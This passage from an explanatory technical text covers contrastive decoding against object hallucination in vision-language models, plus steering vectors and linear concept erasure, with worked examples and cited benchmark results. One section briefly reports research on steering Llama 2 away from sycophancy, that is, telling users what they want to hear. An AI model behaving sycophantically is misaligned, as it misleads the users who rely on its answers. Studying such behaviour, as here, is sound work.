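The corrections described so far adjust one choice from a short list of answers. A model writing a caption chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and its preferences change with each word it has already written, so a single reference response measured in advance is not enough. The usual solution is to run the model twice for every token, once normally and once with part of the input missing or corrupted, and combine the two sets of logits.

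Most of this work concerns models that take both images and text as input. Developers typically build one by attaching an image encoder to a trained language model, which has learned from text that bananas are yellow and that forks are often found on dining tables. Such models sometimes describe objects that are not in the image, which is called object hallucination. Running the model without the image should show what it would write based only on patterns it learned from language.

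### Two passes for every token

For each candidate token, the two passes combine like this:

combined logit = (1 + α) × logit with the image − α × logit without the image

The second pass may use a blank image, a noisy image or no image. Setting α to 0 leaves the model unchanged, and many papers use 1. The general name for the technique is contrastive decoding. It roughly doubles the computing time. *ClearSight* (2025) also reports that subtracting the language priors can make the text less coherent.

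Suppose that α is 1 and that a model is about to name the colour of a banana (the logits are invented):

| | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|
| No image | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Photo of a green banana | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| The same, combined | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| Photo of a yellow banana | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| The same, combined | 4.5 | 5.0 |

On its own, the model would have answered "yellow" for both bananas. The combined logits correct the answer for the green banana but make the answer for the yellow one wrong.

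*CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that explains both cases. Subtraction changes one token's lead over another by α times the difference in how much the image raised each of them. The photo of the yellow banana raised "yellow" by 0.5 and "green" by 2.0, perhaps because of a green stem, so the subtraction favoured "green". The model's prior that bananas are usually yellow was correct here, and the subtraction removed it. An α of 0.5 would have made both answers right, but nobody could have chosen it on that basis without already knowing the colours of the bananas.

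Both passes also take the words generated so far as input. Once a caption mentions a surfboard, that word is in the input to the pass without the image too, so the reference response is free of the image's content only at the first token.

### Keeping only plausible tokens

The formula can promote absurd words. Suppose that, for the photo of the green banana, "mauve" has a logit of −2 with the image and −10 without it. Its combined logit is 2 × (−2) + 10 = 6, which is higher than the 5 for "green". Rare words cause the same problem when we divide across a whole vocabulary.

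Nearly all these methods therefore add a rule, the adaptive plausibility constraint. It keeps a token only if its probability with the image is at least β times that of the most probable token:

p(token | image) ≥ β × highest p(any token | image)

The usual β is 0.1, which means that a token's logit must be within 2.3 of the highest logit. "Mauve" is 5.2 below "yellow", so the rule excludes it. The rule does not prevent the error on the yellow banana, because "green" is only 1.0 below "yellow" and remains eligible.

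The rule also protects grammar and common sense. Even without the image, the model rates "a" as a likely word before "banana", so penalising every word it predicts without the image would also penalise correct grammar. When the model, given the image, assigns almost all the probability to one next word, the rule often leaves only that word, and the subtraction cannot change the choice.

### Why the formula amplifies the image

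Contextual calibration removes the reference response and leaves the evidence. The two-pass formula does something different. Write the log-odds of two tokens without the image as an offset, and the log-odds with the image as the offset plus the image's effect. Then:

combined log-odds = (1 + α) × (offset + effect) − α × offset = offset + (1 + α) × effect

The offset is still there in full, but the image's effect is now 1 + α times as large, so the offset matters less by comparison. The same formula can also be written as a subtraction followed by a multiplication:

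combined logit = (1 + α) × ( logit with the image − α/(1 + α) × logit without it )

α differs from the correction strength defined earlier. When α = 1, that strength is one half, and the formula then doubles the result.

Whether the doubling matters depends on how the program picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest logit, and doubling all the logits doesn't change which token that is. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and doubling the logits makes likely tokens even more likely. Users normally control this with the temperature, a number that divides the logits before softmax. Setting α to 1 has the same effect as subtracting half the reference response and lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5. A test that compares the method with ordinary sampling therefore changes the temperature as well as subtracting the reference response, and the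 plausibility rule also removes unlikely tokens.

### The first results

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, took the reference response from the same image with random noise added. They used a picture of a black banana to show why this might work. As they added noise, the model became less likely to answer "black" and more likely to answer "yellow" or "green". Noise also made models more likely to report objects common in a standard image collection, or often seen beside a dining table.

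The main test was POPE, a set of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The correct answer is yes for half of them. The absent objects are chosen at random in one version, and in the adversarial version they are objects that often appear with the ones in the image. Here are some results on COCO images with α set to 1. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of present objects that get a "yes".

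| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, random | 83.3% → 87.7% | 92.1% → 91.4% | 72.8% → 83.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5, adversarial | 79.0% → 80.9% | 83.1% → 79.5% | 72.8% → 83.3% |
| InstructBLIP, random | 80.7% → 84.5% | 81.7% → 88.6% | 79.2% → 79.3% |

For LLaVA-1.5, recall rose and precision fell, as they would if the model had become more likely to answer yes. These figures imply that its share of "yes" answers rose from about 40% to 46% in the random version and from 44% to 52% in the adversarial one. InstructBLIP, by contrast, answered yes less often and was right more often when it did. But the uncorrected models in all these comparisons chose their answers by random sampling, which is an odd way to answer yes/no questions.

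Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models*, preferred to leave the image out. They asked LLaVA-1.5 about the colour, shape and number of 80 kinds of object without showing it an image, and it still answered confidently, favouring "white", "round" and "many". They then tried two corrections: contextual calibration with the missing image as the null input, and the two-pass formula with α at 1 and β at 0.1. In both, they either deleted the image from the input or replaced it with a meaningless placeholder.

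These are scores for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on parts of MME, another benchmark (higher is better):

| | Objects | Attributes | Reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 313.3 | 260.0 | 317.9 | 891.2 |
| Contextual calibration, image deleted | 335.0 | 315.0 | 302.5 | 952.5 |
| Two passes, noisy image | 303.3 | 283.3 | 312.1 | 898.8 |
| Two passes, image deleted | 316.7 | 296.7 | 279.6 | 893.0 |
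| Two passes, placeholder | 318.3 | 291.7 | 337.5 | 947.5 |

The older method, which needs less computation, did best on objects and attributes but worse on reasoning. Reasoning scores differ by 58 points between deleting the image and replacing it with a placeholder, though the two should be nearly equivalent. Some of this difference is probably chance, since the uncorrected 13-billion-parameter model scores 357 on reasoning in one of the paper's comparisons and 295 in another.

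Zhang and colleagues also report that the two-pass method lowered average accuracy on MMMU, a collection of college exam questions with pictures, from 35.7% to 34.3%. In some subjects the model did as well or better without the pictures, so its text-only answers were worth keeping. They conclude that MMMU is a poor test of whether a model uses images, much as Kumar faulted PIQA.

They found that changing settings alone could produce a gain of this size, which was their most awkward result for the whole approach. Lowering LLaVA-1.5's temperature from 1.0 to 0.2, without any subtraction, raised its F1 score on POPE from 76 to about 84.

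### More yeses and less randomness

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that contrastive decoding does not reduce hallucination at all. They first removed the effect of random sampling by using greedy decoding throughout. Then they compared visual contrastive decoding with two sham methods that make a model say yes more often without looking harder at anything. One adds a line to the prompt telling the model to answer yes if possible. The other changes the answer to yes whenever the two probabilities are close. The table gives LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on COCO images, with its share of "yes" answers in brackets:

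| | Random | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 87.1% (39.2%) | 83.6% (42.6%) |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 88.6% (46.4%) | 81.9% (53.1%) |
| "Answer yes if possible" | 87.6% (40.2%) | 83.7% (44.0%) |
| Close calls become yes | 89.6% (44.2%) | 83.6% (50.1%) |

Changing close calls to yes beat visual contrastive decoding in both versions. Visual contrastive decoding itself helped where the model had been saying yes too seldom and hurt where the extra yeses were mostly wrong. On adversarial questions about GQA, another image collection, the model already said yes 54.0% of the time. The method raised this to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

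The reference pass explains this result. When shown the noisy images from the random version, the model answered "yes" to only 28.2% of the questions, which is reasonable because the noise hides the objects. The null input therefore has a right answer, as "N/A" does in a test for toxic comments, and subtracting that answer pushes the model towards "yes". The model also answered 76.7% of the questions correctly from the noisy images, far above the 50% expected from guessing, so the reference response still contained some of the signal. Visual contrastive decoding fails the first of the five conditions for both reasons.

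Yin and colleagues' second argument is about the plausibility rule. Asked whether a picture contained a mobile phone, LLaVA-1.5 gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so sampling would produce the wrong answer about one time in eleven. With β at 0.1, the cut-off is a tenth of the top probability, or 9.12%, so the rule removes "yes" and the model is certain to answer correctly. On the three versions of the GQA questions, adding only the rule to ordinary sampling raised accuracy by 1.6, 1.3 and 1.2 points, while full visual contrastive decoding raised it by 2.8, 1.4 and 1.3. The rule accounts for a little over half of the gain in the first version, where the shift towards "yes" may explain the rest, and for nearly all of it in the other two.

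*Towards Robust Multimodal Learning in the Open World* (2025) also tested contrastive methods on POPE with greedy decoding. It found that they improved results on the adversarial version and made them slightly worse on the random one, the reverse of Yin and colleagues' results on COCO.

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, put the question in a form that suits any subtraction. On a yes/no question, the second pass contributes one number to the log-odds. If that number contains information about the picture, replacing it with the same constant for every question should make the answers worse. They tried this on 9,000 POPE questions with LLaVA-1.5:

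| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, no correction | 85.49% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 85.04% |
| The method's average shift (1.23), added to every question | 86.48% |
| The best constant (0.84), added to every question | 86.86% |

The best constant was chosen using the correct answers, but the average shift needed no answers and still beat the method it came from. Running the model a second time for each question did more harm than good here. When the model had wrongly said yes, the method pushed it further toward yes 96.5% of the time. The average push was 3.32 for false yeses and 3.60 for correct ones.

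The same group also measured the share of captions that mentioned an absent object, a test where a shift towards answering yes cannot improve the score. For LLaVA-1.5, the share was 57.4% with sampling, 57.2% with visual contrastive decoding, 53.4% with sampling plus the plausibility rule, and 50.0% with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding also did best on two newer models, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. When Bendre and colleagues replaced the subtraction with random numbers of similar size and kept the plausibility rule, the share was 51.4%.

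One of their arguments is weaker because it counts only objects that appeared in LLaVA-1.5's captions. Visual contrastive decoding had raised the logits of 66.5% of the captioned objects that were absent from the image, and 61.1% of the real ones. Raising a word's logit makes it more likely to appear in the caption, so this count overrepresents raised words of both kinds. Among the ten leading candidates at each step, chosen or not, the figures were 49.7% and 53.3%, which is close to no effect. A different method, self-introspective decoding, raised 38.8% of the absent objects and 58.7% of the real ones, as intended, though only on this model.

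### Better reference passes

That exception matters because the critics' strongest results concern noisy images. Chen and colleagues designed a test that avoids both of Yin's problems. The model sees a picture and picks an object that is in it from five options, so saying yes more often cannot help, and they switched the plausibility rule off. They compared four kinds of reference pass on LLaVA-1.5 with 2,000 pictures, first with α at 1 and then at 3:

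| Reference pass | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 | Errors fixed / introduced, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 71.1% | – |
| Noisy image | 69.2% | 63.3% | 62 / 100 |
| Misleading instruction | 77.5% | 83.2% | 135 / 8 |
| Only the least relevant parts of the image (self-introspective decoding) | 81.5% | 77.2% | 288 / 81 |
| Image features altered according to attention (AvisC) | 83.1% | 87.2% | 255 / 15 |

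Across four models and two question formats, the last two methods beat the uncorrected model every time, and the noisy image never did, so the choice of reference pass makes a large difference. Tripling α triples every adjustment, which helped the methods whose adjustments were nearly always in the right direction and hurt the other two.

Chen and colleagues measured a 12-point gain in accuracy with sampling, but some of it may come from the amplification in the formula, which makes sampling less random even when the second pass adds no information. A comparison with greedy decoding would show how much of the gain remains.

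Other proposals are designed to meet the five conditions more directly. *Cross-Image Contrastive Decoding* (2025) uses a different real photograph as the reference, on the grounds that language habits stay the same from one picture to the next. This resembles a chemist's sample blank because the reference is the kind of input the model usually receives. If the second photograph also contains a banana, however, the subtraction removes part of the signal.

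Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HALMES*, keep the existing reference passes but use them less. They observed that subtracting at every token sometimes spoils a correct caption, so their program monitors how the model divides its attention between the image and the text. It subtracts only where the pattern resembles those that preceded hallucinated objects in training examples.

### Leaving out a document or a prompt

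The same formula works without images. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, used it to make models rely on a document in the prompt instead of their memory. Their example is a model that has read that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, yet still answers "two" when asked how many times it has won. Their method, context-aware decoding, takes the reference response from the same question without the document. Written with probabilities, it makes the amplification easy to see:

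new p(token) ∝ p(token | document, question) × ( p(token | document, question) / p(token | question) )^α

The first factor is the model's ordinary prediction. The second is the ratio from PMI scoring, raised to the power α. PMI scoring uses that ratio alone, but context-aware decoding multiplies it by a prediction that already reflects the document, so the document's effect counts 1 + α times. If the document doesn't change a token's probability, the ratio is 1 and α has no effect.

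Shi and colleagues tested it on Natural Questions, where a document contains the answer, and on an altered version in which they replaced the answer in the document with a random name. They used greedy decoding with α at 1. The table gives the percentage of exactly matching answers:

| | Original documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 23.8 → 34.0 | 9.6 → 37.7 |
| OPT 30B | 29.4 → 35.5 | 14.7 → 29.0 |
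| FLAN-T5 11B | 85.5 → 82.5 | 73.0 → 77.1 |

This is better evidence than the early image results, because greedy decoding rules out less random sampling as the cause and no bias towards answering "yes" is possible. However, the altered documents are a one-sided test, because the memorised answer is always wrong there and weakening it can hardly do harm. The gains on the original documents are more informative, because the memorised answer should mostly match the document on those questions. This suggests that the models gained from using the document more, and not only from relying less on memorised answers.

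With the method, FLAN-T5 lost 3 points on Natural Questions, which was in its training data, because it already used the documents well and its memory was probably often right. The method suits cases where the user trusts the document more than the model, as with recent news. If the documents come from an unreliable search, the user may want to keep the influence of the model's memory.

Classifier-free guidance goes further and leaves out the whole prompt. It began in image generators, which remove noise from a picture step by step and estimate the noise at each step twice, with and without the user's description:

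combined estimate = (1 + α) × estimate with the description − α × estimate without it

In a language model, the two estimates are the logits with and without the prompt, and raising α makes the text follow the prompt more closely. The purpose is to amplify the prompt's effect rather than to remove an error, so it makes little sense to ask what the correct reading should have been. The user chooses α according to how much emphasis they want. If it is too high, the text exaggerates whatever distinguishes this prompt from others.

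### Subtracting the context instead

A user may also want the input to have less effect. Xia (2025), in *Beyond Hidden-Layer Manipulation*, studied multiple-choice questions preceded by a passage that nudges the model towards a social stereotype. Xia's method, contextual contrast decoding, compares the logits with and without the passage and subtracts the difference:

corrected logit = logit with − γ × ( logit with − logit without )

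This is the two-pass formula with α = −γ. A positive α amplifies the passage, and a positive γ weakens it. At γ = 1 the passage cancels completely, leaving the logits that the model would have given without it, and above 1 the correction pushes past that point. Here are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on StereoSet, a collection of questions about gender, race and profession:

| | Stereotype | Opposite of the stereotype | Unrelated answer |
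|---|---|---|---|
| With the passage | 61.5% | 36.5% | 1.7% |
| Without the passage | 18.5% | 77.3% | 4.2% |
| Corrected, γ = 1 | 31.7% | 58.3% | 9.6% |
| Corrected, γ = 2 | 16.5% | 61.4% | 19.5% |

The third row should match the second but does not, and Xia does not explain why. Raising γ to 2 reduced stereotyped answers further, but almost one in five answers was unrelated. A second version penalises tokens more if they are close in meaning to the passage. At its best-balanced setting, it gave 23.4% stereotyped and 7.6% unrelated answers. Deleting the passage did better than this version on every column and needs one pass instead of two. Subtraction is worth considering only when the passage also contains something the model needs, but a full subtraction would remove that too.

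Xia's target is also doubtful, because it counts the opposite of the stereotype as the fair answer, so a higher share of those answers is always better. A model with no preference would choose the stereotype and its opposite about equally often. By that standard, choosing the stereotype 18.5% of the time and its opposite 77.3% of the time is a strong bias against the stereotype.

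## Choosing the baseline for a steering vector

Subtraction can also be applied to a model's internal activations. A model processes text in layers, and its activations between two layers are a list of numbers for each token (1,600 in GPT-2 XL). Each list is a point in space, and differences in meaning often appear as differences in direction. If positive reviews tend to lie on one side of this space and negative ones on the other, pushing the activations towards the positive side should make the model write more positively.

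The push is a steering vector. To build one, a researcher runs the model on texts that have some trait, averages their activations at one layer, and subtracts a baseline:

steering vector = average activations on texts with the trait − baseline

The researcher then adds a multiple of it at that layer while the model writes:

new activations = activations + c × steering vector

A larger c steers harder, and a negative c steers away from the trait.

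The baseline is the reference response. Its size matters less for a steering vector than for a classifier, where the response to "N/A" fixed the cut-off, because the user can compensate for a vector that is too short by raising the coefficient c. A vector that points in the wrong direction is a worse problem, so the baseline should match the texts in everything except the trait.

### Three baselines in two dimensions

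Suppose activations have only two dimensions, format and sentiment. Positive reviews average (5, 2), negative reviews average (5, −2), and all the texts together average (5, 0). A blank prompt gives (0, 0), because it has neither the format of a review nor any sentiment. The last column of the table gives the cosine between each steering vector and the sentiment axis, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

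| Baseline | Activations | Steering vector for "positive" | Cosine with sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank prompt | (0, 0) | (5, 2) | 0.37 |
| Texts with the opposite trait | (5, −2) | (0, 4) | 1 |
| Mean over all texts | (5, 0) | (0, 2) | 1 |

Using the blank prompt as the baseline gives a vector that is mostly format. Adding it to a neutral review at (5, 0) gives (10, 2), which raises sentiment by 2 but also doubles format from its normal value. The blank meets the first of the five conditions because it contains no sentiment, but it lacks the offset that every review shares. A water blank in chemistry has the same fault.

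The other two vectors differ only in length, even when the collection of texts is unbalanced. If 90% of the reviews were positive, the overall mean would be (5, 1.6) and the vector would be (0, 0.4), which is short but still represents only sentiment. The same imbalance harmed batch calibration because it moved the cut-off.

The mean has to come from the right kind of text, in this case reviews. If the user included news, computer code and recipes in the average, the mean might be (3, 0). The vector would then be (2, 2), with a cosine of 0.71, and would make the text more like a review as well as more positive.

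Opposite texts can also differ in more than the trait. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) lists some typical pairs of prompts. The two sentiment prompts are closely matched, with one asking for an enthusiastic review of a product the writer loved and the other for a negative review of one the writer disliked. For formality, one prompt asks for a professional email about quarterly performance and the other for a text to a friend about how the quarter went. These two differ in medium and reader as well as formality, and the vector will contain all three differences.

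### Opposite prompts

Researchers still use methods established in early experiments on models that are small by today's standards. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built each vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" minus "Hate". They call this activation addition. Adding the vector changed GPT-2 XL's continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult to "you are so beautiful".

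They also used a blank baseline, subtracting the activations on an empty prompt from those on the word "weddings". When the resulting vector was added at the best layer, over 90% of the texts contained words about weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. The blank baseline probably did little harm because the other prompt was a single word, which had hardly any format to carry over into the vector.

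For a test of sentiment, they had models continue film reviews with the opposite opinion. These are results for OPT, an open model from Meta. Disfluency measures how improbable another model finds the text, so lower is better:

| | Positive to negative | Negative to positive | Disfluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 17.5% | 44.5% | 9.0 and 9.4 |
| Prompting | 30.7% | 36.5% | 53.5 and 50.9 |
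| Steering vector | 43.2% | 56.4% | 24.2 and 21.0 |

Steering did better than prompting in both directions, but the comparison is weak. Turner and colleagues took the figures for rival methods from an earlier paper, in which the model sampled from its whole vocabulary. Their own runs sampled only from the most likely words, and that restriction alone would make their text more fluent.

A single pair of prompts is also a small sample. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) averaged the difference over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contained the same two-option question, but one ended with the letter of the answer that showed the trait and the other ended with the other letter. Everything before the last letter cancels exactly, but the letter itself cancels only if the answer showing the trait is A about as often as B. Otherwise,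 the vector also contains a preference for one letter.

One of the traits Panickssery and colleagues tested was hallucination. On 50 new questions, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the hallucinated answer an average probability of 0.54. Instructing the model not to hallucinate lowered this to 0.47, subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.42, and doing both also gave 0.42. The method was less successful with sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding the vector also lowered it, to 0.60. The researchers acknowledge that better prompts might have worked as well as steering.

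A model usually assigns true answers a higher probability than false ones, so a truthfulness vector built from correct minus wrong answers may point towards whichever answer the model already favours. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) tested this by building one such vector from 80 pairs where the model favoured the correct answer and another from 80 where it favoured the wrong one. The two vectors pointed in opposing directions in the projections the paper examined. Building a vector for truth would therefore require at least including both kinds of question, and the ones the model gets wrong are the more informative test.

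### The mean over ordinary text

Many traits have no clear opposite. It is hard to say what the opposite of a fantasy story is, for example. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, subtract the average activations over a sample of text like the model's training data. They model the activations on each text as a sum:

activations = strength × trait + common offset + noise

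In the models examined, activations cluster around a point far from zero, whatever the text is about. Averaging over many ordinary texts removes most of the noise but leaves this offset, so the mean estimates it.

The words closest to each vector in GPT-2 XL show the effect of the offset. Averaging activations on fantasy, science fiction and sports stories without subtracting anything gave the same top five words for all three genres: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". With the mean subtracted, fantasy gave "enchanted" and "mystical", science fiction gave "humankind" and "interstellar", and sports gave "victorious" and "cheering".

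In a quantitative test, GPT-J performed six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, with a steering vector for each task and no examples. At layer 15, accuracy averaged 29.2% with the raw mean and 45.7% after subtracting the baseline. Most of the gain came from two tasks, naming capitals and translating into French. Subtraction did not help at every layer, and the size of the offset did not predict which layers would benefit.

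Jorgensen and colleagues also compared this baseline with an opposite prompt. They had GPT-2 Small continue toxic comments while steering it with one of two vectors. The first was the mean activation on affectionate texts minus the mean on ordinary texts, and the second was the activation for "Love" minus that for "Hate". The first produced less toxic and more positive text, but it was also built from a whole dataset rather than two words, so the baseline may not explain the difference. When they replaced the affectionate texts with merely non-toxic ones, toxicity fell but the text did not become much more positive.

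A user who has no matched set of opposite examples can use the average over the whole dataset as the baseline. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes subtracting the mean activation of all samples from the mean activation of those that show the behaviour, and calls this a common heuristic. One advantage is that both means come from the same kind of text.

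### Checking a vector against its competitor

Researchers often compare a steering vector with a random vector of the same length, because adding almost any large vector to a model's activations changes what the model writes. Outperforming the random vector shows that the steering vector's direction matters, but not that it represents the trait the vector is named after.

Xu and Sun (2026) ran a stricter test in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*. They built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. The baseline for both was a neutral instruction to give a decision and the reasons for it. They then steered three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on moral dilemmas and had another model score every response from 0 to 1 for each framework.

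Prompting for one framework, Kantian or utilitarian, raised its score and lowered the other's, with a gap of 0.75 to 1 point between the two changes. The steering vectors moved both scores in the same direction. In the main experiment, the effects of the Kantian and utilitarian vectors always differed by less than 1/12 of a point. At the lower strength, a fifth to more than half of the paired responses were identical word for word, though in one model this was mostly because neither vector had changed anything.

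The reason is the one in the two-dimensional example. Any two vectors can be split into a shared part and a part that separates them:

Kantian = shared + specific

utilitarian = shared − specific

With the blank baseline, the vectors for positive and negative reviews are (5, 2) and (5, −2). Their shared part is (5, 0), and their specific parts, (0, 2) and (0, −2), each make up 4/29, or 14%, of the vector's squared length. For the ethical vectors, the specific part was 5% to 8%. Their shared part closely resembled the model's response to a request to apply an unspecified ethical framework. A neutral instruction contains no such request, so subtracting the response to it leaves the effect of the request in the vector.

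Using the competing framework as the baseline removes the shared part, but the resulting vector was still much weaker than prompting. At its natural length, it achieved about a tenth of the separation that prompting did, no better than a push in a random direction. At greater lengths, it reached between a quarter and four tenths before the text quality declined, while a random direction reached at most an eighth. Xu and Sun note that this agrees with *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark on which prompting outperformed steering.

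A neutral baseline worked better for sentiment. Xu and Sun built vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone in the same way, and each moved the text towards its own tone. At twice their natural length, the vectors had a quarter to four tenths of the effect of prompting. Their directions also overlapped much less than those of the two ethical vectors. The neutral baseline may therefore be good enough for sentiment but poor for choosing between two ethical theories. A user can check whether it suits a given case by building a vector for the competing option and comparing the two. The ethical result comes from only 32 situations, and the two models used for scoring agreed only weakly on how Kantian a response was, though their scores led to the same conclusion.

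Another check takes little compute and needs no generated text. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works better when the two sets of texts separate clearly along the line between their means. If texts with and without the trait overlap heavily on that line, even a well-chosen baseline is unlikely to give a useful vector.

### Side effects on other abilities

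To check whether the wedding vector damaged GPT-2 XL's general knowledge, Turner and colleagues had the steered model complete nearly 30,000 factual sentences. The right answer was among its top guesses almost as often as without steering. Fluency suffered more in the sentiment test, where steering made text 1.5 to 3 times as improbable by the disfluency measure.

Panickssery and colleagues measured general ability on 570 MMLU exam questions, rewritten to have two options each. Without steering, the 13-billion-parameter model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63. They describe the effect of steering as not significant, and for most vectors this average stayed between 0.59 and 0.65. But subtracting the hallucination vector, as someone would to make the model more truthful, lowered it to 0.57. Guessing would give 0.50, so the model lost nearly half its lead over chance. Evidently,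 steering that reduces hallucination on one set of questions can make a model less sure of the right answer on another.

They also found that large values of c made the text worse, so they limited the strength. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested several ways of combining vectors, and both the traits and the coherence of the text weakened as the number of vectors grew. The same study found that vectors worked best for traits that affect a text's overall structure and style. Vectors built from prompts about style lost much of their effect when applied to summaries or emails.

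### Erasing a trait

A steering vector shifts the model's representation of every text by the same amount. Subtracting a "positive" vector makes a positive review neutral, but it also makes a neutral review negative. To stop a model from using a trait at all, the correction has to shift each text by a different amount, so that texts with and without the trait have the same average representation.

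Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, give a formula that does this with the smallest possible change to the activations, measured by the average squared distance:

erased x = x − W⁺ P W (x − mean)

W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and no two directions are correlated. P keeps only the part that varies with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two values, such as positive and negative, the formula simplifies to:

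erased x = x − k × d

k = dᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − mean) / ( dᵀ Σ⁻¹ d )

Here d is the difference between the two groups' means, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Because d is also the steering vector with the opposite trait as its baseline, LEACE moves texts along the same line as that vector, but k depends on the text. In the review example, with half the reviews positive and format and sentiment uncorrelated, d is (0, 4). An average positive review has a k of 0.5 and moves from (5, 2) to (5, 0). An average negative review has a k of −0.5 and moves to the same point.

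Once the two groups have the same mean, no linear classifier (one that adds up the activations with fixed weights) can predict the concept better than a classifier that ignores the activations. Belrose and colleagues prove this and its converse, that if the means differ at all, some linear classifier can do better.

The formula measures deviations from the mean because zero has no special meaning in activation space. Suppose positive reviews have a sentiment of 5 and negative ones 1, in equal numbers, so the mean is 3. Moving both groups to 3 shifts each by 2, for an average squared shift of 4. Moving both to zero would hide the sentiment just as well, but the shifts would be 5 and 1, for an average squared shift of 13. The extra 9, which is the squared distance between zero and the mean, is unnecessary. Worse, the later layers would receive a value that ordinary reviews never produce.

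*MidSteer* (2026) proves that removing a trait with a plain steering vector gives the same result as LEACE if the activations average zero and vary equally and independently in every direction. Jorgensen and colleagues' measurements show that real activations do not average zero.

Belrose and colleagues tested the difference by erasing parts of speech, such as noun and verb, at every layer of several models. They compared LEACE with SAL, an earlier method that measures from zero and ignores correlations, and with erasing the same number of random directions. The figures are the models' errors in predicting text, in bits per byte, so lower is better:

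| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.69 |
| Word frequencies alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 |

Erasing random directions did almost no harm, so the losses come from what the methods erased, not from erasure itself. SAL did far more damage than LEACE, although both hide the same concept. SAL takes both shortcuts at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the damage came from measuring from zero. Even LEACE made the largest Pythia model worse than a table of word frequencies, so a model may depend heavily on a concept that the user wants to remove.

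Erasing a narrower concept does less damage to a model's other abilities. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares erasing sentiment or negation from BERT, an older Google model, with random erasures of the same strength. Eight of 11 checks that each erasure affected the tasks it should and spared the others passed. One of the three failures was on a task so easy that the erasure had little chance of showing an effect.

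### When the concept goes with something useful

Belrose and colleagues also used LEACE to erase gender from BERT's activations on short biographies, then had a classifier predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the typical gap in accuracy between women and men in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they trained a new classifier on the erased activations, accuracy recovered to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158. LEACE had made the average activations for women and men equal overall, but not necessarily within a profession such as nursing or surgery.

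The difference between the averages for women and men comes partly from gender itself, within each profession, and partly from women and men having different professions. LEACE removes the sum of these two parts. Removing the second part discards information about professions, and removing only the sum doesn't ensure that the first part is gone from each profession.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, measured such a loss in language models. They gave the models sentences about people's jobs and recorded the odds that the next word would be "he" rather than "she". Some job titles, such as "waitress", state a gender, while others, such as "plumber", only suggest one through a stereotype. Each title had a factual score and a stereotype score. In Llama 3 8B, one more point on the stereotype score multiplied the odds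 of "he" by 3.98, and one more point on the factual score multiplied them by 19.02, where a factor of 1 would mean no effect.

| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | Fact |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLICE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

LEACE removed the stereotype but also about 31% of the factual effect on the log-odds scale. Holstege and colleagues' own method, SPLICE, also requires the activations to keep their covariance with the information to be preserved. It kept more of the factual effect here, but in Llama 2 7B it raised the factor for factual gender from 15.71 to 24.27, so the model relied on it more than before any erasure. SPLICE also needs a label for whatever the user wants to keep, and it sometimes failed when applied to a model's middle layers.

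*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that part of this conflict is unavoidable. Its main example is chest X-rays, where the task is to detect a collapsed lung and the concept to hide is a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. Any score that detects collapsed lungs will therefore be higher on average for images with a tube, even if it doesn't depend on the tube itself. Making the two averages equal requires lowering the scores of images with a tube. If the score separates the two diagnoses by the same amount with and without a tube, the reduction must be 0.77 of that amount, the difference between 88% and 11%.

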